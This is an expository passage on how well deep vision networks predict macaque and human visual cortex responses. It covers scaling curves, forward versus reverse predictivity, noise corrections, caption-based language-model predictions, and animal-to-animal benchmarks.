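A newer network on a leaderboard may be larger, have more training data, and use a different design and training procedure, so it is difficult to tell which of these changed its fit to IT. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training over 600 networks and varying the design, the number of parameters and the number of training photographs separately. For example, they trained the same network on 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 photographs per category, and on the full set.

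They scored the networks on public Brain-Score data for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. The IT data were responses to 2,560 images, recorded at the 168 sites from the 2014 studies. They fitted a regression to 90% of the images and tested it on the other 10%, and did this ten times.

Fit to the brain improved with the amount of computation used in training, then levelled off. They summarise the average over V1, V2, V4 and IT with the curve

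S = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16),

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. With 10¹⁷ operations, the curve gives a score of 0.35. With 10¹⁹ it gives 0.42, and with 10²¹ it gives 0.45. Each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the remaining distance to 0.48.

The plateau of 0.48 is an average of correlations over V1, V2, V4 and IT, and is unrelated to the 48% of IT variance that HMO explained in 2014. IT gained more from scale than the other three areas did, so the average understates how much training improves the fit to IT.

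The networks' pattern of errors kept becoming more like that of primates as training grew. The curve for behaviour, S = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06), approaches a perfect match, but so slowly that a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, a hundred billion times as many as the largest example above. An extrapolation that long is not evidence that larger networks will match primate behaviour perfectly.

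Adding training photographs improved the fit more than adding parameters did. Scaling up the networks alone would bring the neural average to 0.44 at most, while scaling up the data would bring it to 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet, a collection of photographs in 565 everyday categories. The kind of image mattered too. Training on photographs of places gave a worse fit than the curve predicted, and training on more than a million handwritten digits hardly improved the fit.

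### The scaling curve and eight datasets

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the study to eight datasets. Three are recordings from macaque neurons, and the others are human brain measurements made with fMRI, electrodes on the scalp or magnetic sensors. The general form of their curve is

S = *E* − *A* (*X* + 10^*λ*)^(−*α*).

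- S is the score, the correlation between predicted and real responses after correction for noise.
- *X* is the quantity that grows: the number of training photographs, the number of parameters or the amount of computation.
- *E* is the level that the score approaches as *X* becomes very large.
- *A* sets the size of the shortfall below *E*.
- *α* sets how fast the shortfall shrinks. When *X* is large, multiplying it by 10 divides the shortfall by 10^*α*.
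- 10^*λ* delays the rise. If *λ* is 2, increasing *X* from 1 to 10 changes the sum in brackets only from 101 to 110, so the score barely moves. Increasing *X* from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the sum from 1,100 to 10,100, and the delay has almost no effect.

Gokce and Schrimpf introduced the delay *λ* because vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, improve very little in how well they match the brain until they have a fair amount of training data. Older convolutional designs match it moderately well even before training. Gokce and colleagues leave *λ* out where the curve fits better without it.

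Scores levelled off in all eight datasets. The differences between designs were large when training data were scarce but shrank as the data increased. The researchers fitted the curves only to networks they had trained themselves, on up to 1.4 million photographs, but 12 ready-made networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, followed the same curves.

That check matters because the curve can only rise or flatten when *A* and *α* are positive, so a decline at high *X* would lower the fitted value of *E*. If the match to the brain dropped sharply at large scale, the 12 networks should have fallen clearly below the curves.

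Gokce and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy correlated with fit to IT alone at 0.83 in the recordings of Majaj and colleagues and at 0.82 in those of Papale and colleagues. The correlations for V4 were lower, at 0.70 and 0.78. However, the analysis included many poor networks, some of them trained on one photograph per category. The steep rise in fit below 70% accuracy could produce a high correlation even if fit to IT stopped improving at that level.

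Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. These figures are averages over all areas and datasets, and the accuracy range includes the rise between 40% and 70%. Calculating the correlation for IT alone among networks above 70% would test Linsley and colleagues' claim much more directly.

### Tuning networks on brain data

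Training on brain recordings might raise the fit even if training on photographs can't raise it much further. Gokce and colleagues first fitted a linear map from a network's features to the recordings. They then froze the map and adjusted the network's weights to improve its predictions. Between batches of brain data, they kept training the network on ImageNet to preserve its ability to recognise objects.

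One small vision transformer's average score over all areas and datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A larger transformer's score rose from 0.539 to 0.547. Two convolutional designs benefited little, and some of their scores fell.

The improvement is small but does not seem to be an accident. Tuning on one dataset usually raised the scores on others, even those from a different kind of measurement. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, tuning made the scores worse. The average also includes scalp recordings, on which every network scores poorly. On the recordings of Majaj and colleagues, which cover V4 and IT, the score rose from 0.714 with 1% of the tuning data to 0.724 with all of it.

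The gains were still growing when the researchers had used all their recordings, so larger datasets may help more. Stronger tuning, with a higher learning rate and longer training, lowered the average score by 0.058.

### More data for the map

Fitting the regression on more images had the largest effect on the score. Over the range that Gokce and colleagues tested, each doubling of the number of images added roughly the same amount, with the network unchanged.

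In the dataset of Papale and colleagues, the monkeys saw each of about 22,000 training images only once, so a single response is an unreliable measure of what drives a recording site most strongly. Using more images averages out the noise and helps separate features that happened to vary together in a smaller sample.

With all of those images, a linear map scored 0.80 on this dataset, averaged over V1, V4 and IT. The fitted curve levels off slightly above 0.9, which suggests that a sizeable part of the shortfall comes from having too little data to fit the map. For four of the human datasets, the curves reach 1.0, but this extrapolates far beyond the data and doesn't mean that the networks contain everything the human brain does.

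The form of the map also matters. The linear maps had 230 million weights on average, nearly four times as many as Krizhevsky and colleagues' whole network. Gokce and colleagues also tried a map with about a tenth as many weights as the linear maps. It learns which parts of the image to use and shares most of its weights between subjects.

| What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
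| Small transformer tuned on brain data, average over eight datasets | 0.529 | 0.535 |
| Larger transformer tuned on brain data, average over eight datasets | 0.539 | 0.547 |
| Linear map replaced with the shared map, average over six datasets | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Linear map replaced with the shared map, V1, V4 and IT in two monkeys | 0.801 | 0.846 |

In the last row, a new map raised the score by 0.045, whereas tuning raised the overall average by less than 0.01. The linear map did better than the shared map on two of the six datasets. But a comparison of two networks can't show which one matches IT better if one had a better map or more images.

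### Why the two groups disagree

Both groups agree that gains in ImageNet accuracy no longer bring large improvements in fit to the brain, but they disagree about whether the fit falls as accuracy keeps rising. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

| | Linsley and colleagues, 2023 recordings | Gokce and Schrimpf |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 14 photographs per monkey, at many positions | 2,560 images for V4 and IT |
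| IT recordings | 95 neurons in face patches | 168 sites, not chosen for faces |
| Networks | 135 ready-made | Over 600 trained for the study |
| Score | Correlation across the parts of one photograph | Correlation across images |
| Trend | Limit set by the best networks | Curve fitted to all networks |

Differences in the images and recording sites probably explain part of the disagreement. Relying on backgrounds greatly lowers a network's score when the score depends on where in a photograph a face-patch neuron responds. It may lower the score much less when each image has one main object on an unrelated background and the score depends on differences between images.

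They can't explain all of it, however. The Brain-Score analysis in Linsley and colleagues' 2025 paper and Gokce and Schrimpf's study both use the same IT dataset as Yamins and colleagues. On essentially the same recordings, Linsley and colleagues see a decline, while Gokce and Schrimpf see a plateau. The two analyses otherwise differ mainly in which networks they compare and how they summarise the trend.

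Brain-Score lets people submit networks under pseudonyms, often with little information about how they trained them. Some entrants design networks to resemble the brain, and these may have high IT scores but only moderate accuracy. Others submit networks built for high accuracy. With both kinds in the mix, IT scores would fall as accuracy rises among the best networks, even if making any particular network more accurate didn't lower its IT score. Linsley and colleagues' tests of ready-made networks reduce this problem, because they all come from one software library and finished their training on ImageNet. But the networks still differ in size, data and training procedure.

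Controlled training shows the effect of scale more clearly, but it covers fewer kinds of network. Most networks in the scaling studies were trained on ImageNet or EcoSet alone, and few are likely to be among the most accurate. The decline might come from unusual training methods that only the most accurate networks use. Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 ready-made networks, including large ones trained on internet data, and found a plateau in those too.

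As networks are given more photographs, parameters and computation, their fit to IT eventually plateaus, with no clear sign of a decline. However, the network at the top of an accuracy leaderboard is often not the best model of IT, and on some recordings it is clearly worse than older networks.

Small differences in rank deserve little weight in either case. *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that such rankings often fail to distinguish between different models and change with the method.

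### What a score owes to the network and to the map

A score for predicting IT depends on both the network and the fitted map. Comparing networks with the same kind of map, the same images and the same recording sites shows how much the network contributes, while changing the map or the number of images for a fixed network shows how much the map contributes.

Both contributions are substantial. With the method held constant, training on ordinary photographs, without any brain data, greatly improves the fit to IT, so the map can't be responsible for that improvement. But Gokce and Schrimpf found that some convolutional networks partly predicted neural responses before any training, when their match to primate behaviour was almost zero. These results, like those from the random networks that Storrs and colleagues fitted to human IT, show that a score well above zero is not evidence that a network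 has learned to recognise anything. An untrained network of the same design is a more useful baseline than zero.

Fitting can also hide differences between networks, so it may account for some of the convergence in the scaling studies. However, Gokce and colleagues found a similar but weaker levelling-off with measures that need no fitting.

Two networks can be equally accurate, and even give nearly identical answers, yet differ noticeably in how well they predict IT. Huang and colleagues changed a trained network's weights in many small steps, choosing each step to leave the outputs almost the same and then correcting any drift. In ImageNet-trained vision transformers, the resulting internal features differed more from the originals than those of separately trained networks with other designs did. In one network, the IT score ranged from 0.546 to 0.627 while the outputs stayed matched.

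## Predicting the network from the brain

The 2014 regressions, Brain-Score and the scaling studies all measure forward predictivity, which is how well a network's features predict activity in IT. The regression can give a weight near zero to any feature that doesn't help, so having thousands of features with no counterpart in IT barely lowers a network's score. Reverse predictivity is how well IT responses predict the activity of the network's units. The extra features do lower this score, because every unit counts towards it.

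### Extra features and missing features

Suppose IT has only two features, *a* and *b*, and we can record both without noise. Two other features, *c* and *d*, are not in IT. All four vary independently and by the same amount from image to image. The table shows how four networks would score, measured by the average share of variance explained.

| Units in the network | Forward | Reverse | Combined |
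|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| *a*+*c*, *a*−*c*, *b*+*d*, *b*−*d* | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| *a* | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The second network has all of IT's features and an equal number of unrelated ones, *c* and *d*. It predicts IT perfectly because the regression gives those zero weight, but IT can predict only half of the network's units.

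The third network holds the same information as the second in a different arrangement. Adding its first two units cancels *c* and leaves *a*, so forward predictivity is still perfect. But IT explains half the variance of every unit, instead of all the variance of half the units. We could sort the second network's units into those that IT shares and those it doesn't, but we couldn't sort the third's this way.

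The fourth network has no *b*, so it predicts only half of IT, but IT predicts its single unit perfectly. Using reverse predictivity alone would therefore favor networks that leave out features. The combined score is 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*), where *F* and *R* are the forward and reverse scores, and it is low if either is low. It is 67% for both the networks with extra features and the one with a missing feature, so the separate scores are needed to tell them apart.

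Reverse predictivity also depends on how many times a feature is repeated. If the second network had 100 copies of *c*, its score would fall from 50% to 2%, even though the network would contain no new information.

### Units that IT cannot predict

Muzellec and Kar (2026) applied this test to macaque IT in *Reverse Predictivity*. The images were 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic scenes of ten objects, such as a bear, a car and a face, plus 300 pictures of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

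Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT responses could not predict. But between monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks represent images along dimensions that are "biologically inaccessible".

They divide the units into "common" ones, which IT predicts well, and "unique" ones, which it does not. The common units matter more for behaviour. An earlier conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), gives some details of this comparison. The researchers recorded from 288 IT sites in two macaques telling objects apart in 45 two-way tasks, and collected responses from 80 people. In AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet and a vision transformer, the 10% of units that IT predicted best gave better predictions of human and monkey performance than the 10% it predicted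 worst.

This fits the idea that primates recognise objects using the features they share with the networks. It could also arise because a unit that responds to only a handful of images is hard to predict from anything and of little use for telling objects apart. Muzellec and Kar found the same pattern within the brain, where the IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted well were better at predicting human behaviour. Noise could contribute to that result, since a noisy neuron is hard to predict and also predicts behaviour poorly.

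Muzellec's talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that larger networks, and networks optimised for a single task, had higher forward predictivity but lower reverse predictivity, and that training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks could improve both.

Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, suggests that networks are less constrained than brains and so learn many brittle features, which help on the training images but do not generalise. He supports this with Muzellec and Kar's finding that reverse predictivity is higher in adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny image changes designed to mislead it, which should discourage brittle features.

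Other research has found that networks and brains share a small set of dimensions, which seems to conflict with this result. Mineault thinks both findings can be right. The methods that reveal the shared dimensions give most weight to high-variance dimensions, so they would barely detect the many low-variance dimensions a network can also have. Reverse predictivity is more sensitive to these because it normally scores each unit relative to that unit's own variance.

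### Could a shortage of recording sites explain it?

A network layer can have thousands of units, while the monkey recordings cover a few hundred sites. This difference could make the reverse score lower than the forward score even if the two systems were identical. Suppose IT varies along 576 independent dimensions of equal strength, and a network is an exact copy of it. The network's units predict every IT site perfectly. But 288 sites can capture at most 288 of the 576 dimensions, so on average they explain only half the variance of a network unit. The network would score 100% forward and 50% reverse, even though it has no features that IT lacks.

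The real penalty is probably smaller, because a few strong dimensions carry much of the variance in IT, and a few hundred sites can capture those well. The penalty is also likely to differ between networks, because a network that spreads its variance over many weak dimensions is harder to predict from a small sample of sites.

The symmetry between monkeys does not rule out this explanation, because a shortage of sites would lower the scores equally in both directions if both animals contribute similar numbers of similarly noisy sites.

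One remedy is to draw as many units from the network as there are recording sites and add matching noise, as the 2014 study did for decoding. This makes the forward test fairer, but it can hide a real mismatch. If we draw two units at random from the network with units *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on average one of them will be a feature of IT, so the sample explains 50% of IT and IT explains 50% of the sample. The scores are symmetric, although half the network's features have no counterpart in the brain. The exact copy with 576 dimensions would also score 50% in both directions if we drew 288 of its units.

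We can distinguish these cases by using the same IT sites to predict both another monkey's IT sites and the network's units. In the first case, where IT has only *a* and *b*, one monkey's recordings would predict another's perfectly but explain only half the network. In the second, 288 sites would explain about 50% of both the other monkey's responses and the network's. A large gap between the two scores would therefore be much better evidence of a mismatch than symmetry between monkeys is, provided both scores are corrected for noise in the same way.

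Even a clear gap would not show that the brain lacks the missing features, because another visual area, such as V4, or unrecorded neurons in IT might represent them. The gap could also arise because the regression is linear. Thobani and colleagues found that linear regression was only moderately accurate at predicting one copy of a network from another trained from different starting weights, so we should expect a linear map from IT to fall short even for a network that closely resembles IT.

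### Noise on the other side of the regression

Neural responses are noisy and the network's units are not, so the noise is in the targets in forward prediction and in the predictors in reverse prediction.

Suppose signal makes up 75% of the variance at one recording site, and a network unit equals that signal exactly. The unit explains 75% of the site's variance, and dividing by the noise ceiling of 0.75 gives 100%. When the site is used to predict the unit, the noisy site also explains 75% of the unit's variance. The unit is perfectly repeatable, so a ceiling based on the unit would be 1 and the score would stay at 75%.

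A version of the test for Brain-Score avoids this by basing the ceiling on the consistency of the recording sites instead, as Muzellec describes in its notes, *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (2026). For the recordings of Majaj and colleagues, the ceiling is 0.88, and AlexNet scores 0.10.

This kind of correction works with one site but can overcorrect with several, because the regression already averages out some of the noise. If ten sites carry the same signal, which makes up 75% of each site's variance, and their noise is independent, their average explains about 97% of the unit's variance. Dividing that by 0.75 would give 129%. This error would raise the network's score, so it can't explain a score as low as 0.10.

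Noise could still hide weak features. If 12% of the variance at each of 288 sites is noise, a feature that makes up 1% of the variance at every site is about 96% recoverable, assuming the noise is independent and nothing else interferes. Under the same assumptions, a feature that makes up 0.01% is only about 19% recoverable. IT might therefore contain faint versions of some features that look absent from the recordings.

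### Changing how a network spreads its variance

Reverse predictivity can change greatly while the recordings stay the same. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained versions of one network that differed in how they spread their variance over dimensions.

The network was a ResNet-50, a convolutional design with 50 layers. It trained without labels on 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Kostousov and colleagues then added a second training objective concerning the variance in one late layer.

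To set this goal, the program finds the direction in which the layer's responses vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the share of variance in direction *i* is proportional to *i*^(−*α*), a larger *α* means that the first few directions hold more of the variance. The first direction has about 3 times as much variance as the tenth when *α* = 0.5, and about 32 times as much when *α* = 1.5. The program estimates *α* for each batch of images and adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the distance between *α* and a chosen target.

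The researchers started with the 2014 studies' recordings from 168 IT sites, made with 3,200 images, and kept only the more reliable sites. They did not use the recordings in training. The table compares the unaltered network with the most strongly altered ones (*α* between 1.2 and 1.6).

| | Unaltered | Most strongly altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse predictivity | 12% | 29% |
| Combined score | About 20% | 31% |

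Forward predictivity fell, apparently by more than the "modest" reduction Kostousov and colleagues describe. A combined score of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply a forward score of about 33% for the altered networks. The same calculation gives 60% for the unaltered network, although rounding means the true figure could be as low as the mid-40s. On these numbers, the altered networks lost at least a fifth of their forward predictivity, and perhaps nearly half.

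The best-predicted fifth of units improved most. In the most strongly altered networks, IT explained 45% of the variance in these units, and the units explained 37% of the variance in IT. At intermediate values of *α*, the two percentages were nearly equal.

The experiment shows that recording from 168 sites does not necessarily produce a low reverse score, but it doesn't settle whether the altered networks are more like IT. A network with fewer strong dimensions is easier to predict from a small sample of any system that shares those dimensions, so we would also expect the reverse score to rise if the shortage of sites were the problem. In the toy example, a network loses forward predictivity and gains reverse predictivity when it drops features, including some that IT has.

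Another reason for caution is that the combined score kept rising as *α* increased past about 1, the value earlier work had estimated for visual cortex. Making the network's variance more concentrated than the brain's therefore improved its score. Kostousov and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty may change other properties of the network, and that they tested one design, one layer and one set of recordings.

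### Predicting IT from captions

A model that works nothing like a visual system can also get a good forward score. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) predicted brain responses to 1,000 photographs using language models that never received the photographs. They gave each language model five captions per photograph and averaged the resulting features, then fitted a map from these features to the brain, as they did for vision networks.

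| Average prediction score | Vision networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque IT | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Macaque V1 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.34 | 0.18 |

In macaque IT, the language models scored about three quarters as high as the vision networks, based on 394 recording sites in five monkeys. The drop in V1 was measured in only one monkey, but the human scans show the same drop in early visual areas, so the IT scores were not just the result of a fitted map flexible enough to predict any data.

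Monkeys don't have language, so language can't have shaped their IT. Conwell and colleagues think the result arises because captions and IT both reflect the structure of the visual world. A caption lists many of the things in a scene, such as a dog, a beach and a frisbee, and IT responds to many of them too. The perfect category labels that Yamins and colleagues tested explained only 15% of the variance in IT, but a caption describes much more than one category, and these photographs varied more in content than rendered objects do.

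The people who wrote the captions had already done the visual work, so the language model performed none of the steps from pixels to objects. A forward predictivity score of 0.34 can therefore come from representing the contents of a scene, however the system obtained them. When forward predictivity is used to judge vision networks, only their lead over the language models is evidence of anything more specifically visual. Reverse predictivity would be a useful further test, because IT should not be able to predict features that track grammar or phrasing.

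### Patterns across brain regions

A good model of a particular brain region should predict that region well, and should predict other regions about as well as that region predicts them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests this using fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos.

For each region, the researchers measured how well one person's activity in that region matched another person's activity in every visual region. The resulting list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. For example, V1 should best match V1 in another brain, then match nearby areas fairly well and distant areas poorly. These patterns were consistent across people. The researchers made a similar list for a network's best-matching layer and correlated it with the brain's.

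In an invented example, V1 in one brain scores 1.0 for V1 in another, 0.7 for a middle area and 0.3 for a high-level area. A network layer scores 0.90, 0.95 and 1.0 for the same three regions. The layer predicts V1 well but is not specifically like V1, because its scores rise across the three regions while V1's fall, and the correlation between the two patterns is close to −1.

The study compared 47 networks. With a linear fit, the best of them predicted almost every region at least as well as another person's brain did. But no network matched people's alignment patterns as closely as those patterns matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video without labels, had the highest scores overall but matched the patterns of most regions poorly.

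The main pattern analysis compared distances between responses without fitting, so its results don't apply directly to regression scores. The data also come from human scans, in which each measurement pools a very large number of neurons. A similar test in macaques would need recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in response to the same images, which larger datasets are beginning to provide.

Thobani and colleagues measured specificity in simulated animals, where the right answer was known. They compared *a*, the average dissimilarity between the same layer in different animals, with *b*, the average dissimilarity between different layers. Their score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the score is 0.75. If a stricter method raises *a* to 0.6 and leaves *b* unchanged, the score falls to 0.25, because the method now rates the same layer in two animals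 as dissimilar. Pairing individual units has this weakness, and they found that it even rated some neighbouring layers as less alike than layers further apart. A stricter method is therefore not necessarily better at identifying the right network.

Experimenters can also use the networks to control neurons. A network that represents what drives a neuron should be able to generate a new image that makes the neuron fire at a chosen rate. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading networks that seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed when researchers used them to make such images for monkeys to view. Control is a harder test of a fitted map than prediction, because the generated images can depend on features that the regression included by mistake.

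### Another animal as the standard

None of these scores has an obvious pass mark. Brains differ, so even another monkey's IT would not reach the noise ceiling. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should pass if it differs from a brain no more than brains differ from one another.

Their test has three steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity and calculate the distance between every pair of animals.
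2. Calculate the distance between the model and each animal with the same measure.
3. Compare the two sets of distances. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between them and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

A model of a whole animal must also match the animal's behaviour. Feather and colleagues note that a network with superhuman abilities would not meet this requirement.

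How good the networks look depends on the standard. Suppose a network explains 50% of the explainable variance in one monkey's IT, and another monkey's IT explains 55%. The network then reaches 50% of the noise ceiling but 91% of the level set by the other monkey. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal level on the IT recordings of Majaj and colleagues. They conclude that this benchmark is nearly exhausted and that researchers should move on to new ones. Mineault, by contrast, treats the unexplained half of the variance in IT as the most obvious gap between networks and brains.

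The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the other monkey is at a disadvantage. In the recordings of Majaj and colleagues, a prediction from one animal to the other uses at most 110 noisy features, while a network can supply thousands of noiseless ones. Feather and colleagues correct for noise in both the responses and the fitted predictions, but not for unrecorded neurons. With more recording sites, the animals would probably predict each other better, which would raise the standard.

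*Only Brains Align with Brains* used two references for the human scans: prediction from one other person, and prediction from the average of the other nine. The average set a substantially higher standard, because averaging removes noise and individual quirks. The paper suggests that the average may be a more meaningful target than the single brain that Feather and colleagues propose.

Using so few animals also weakens the statistical test. With two monkeys, there are two predictions between animals, one in each direction, and two from the network to an animal. There are only six ways to choose which two of the four scores are the network's, so a one-sided permutation test can't produce a *p*-value below 1/6. The result could never be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, however bad the network was. The conclusion would then depend entirely on the requirement that the network's distances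 are not systematically larger, and two animals give little idea of how much monkeys normally vary.

Feather and colleagues leave the measure of similarity to the researcher, and each measure gives a separate test. They see this flexibility as an advantage because different scientific questions call for different measures. But readers learn little from a claim that a network passes the test unless the researcher names the measure. In the human scans, the best networks reached the standard with a linear fit but did not appear to reach it when the researchers compared distances between responses.

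The strict two-way maps of Thobani and colleagues would narrow the choice of networks. A network with many features that IT lacks could pass the forward test, which uses the network to predict IT. It would fail the reverse test if one animal's IT recordings predicted another animal's much better than they predicted the network.

Even a two-way score is an average, so two systems can get the same score by predicting different parts of a brain response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined which parts each system predicts. They used fMRI scans of areas V1 to V4 in eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times. They first identified the dimensions of each person's responses that recurred across repeated viewings, then measured how much of each dimension appeared in predictions from another person's brain or from a network.

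Other people's brain responses recovered about 96% of the most repeatable dimension and a weighted average of 87% across the first ten. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network predicted the responses about equally accurately but recovered different dimensions. Comparing each dimension with what another person's brain recovers can show these differences, which an overall score would miss.
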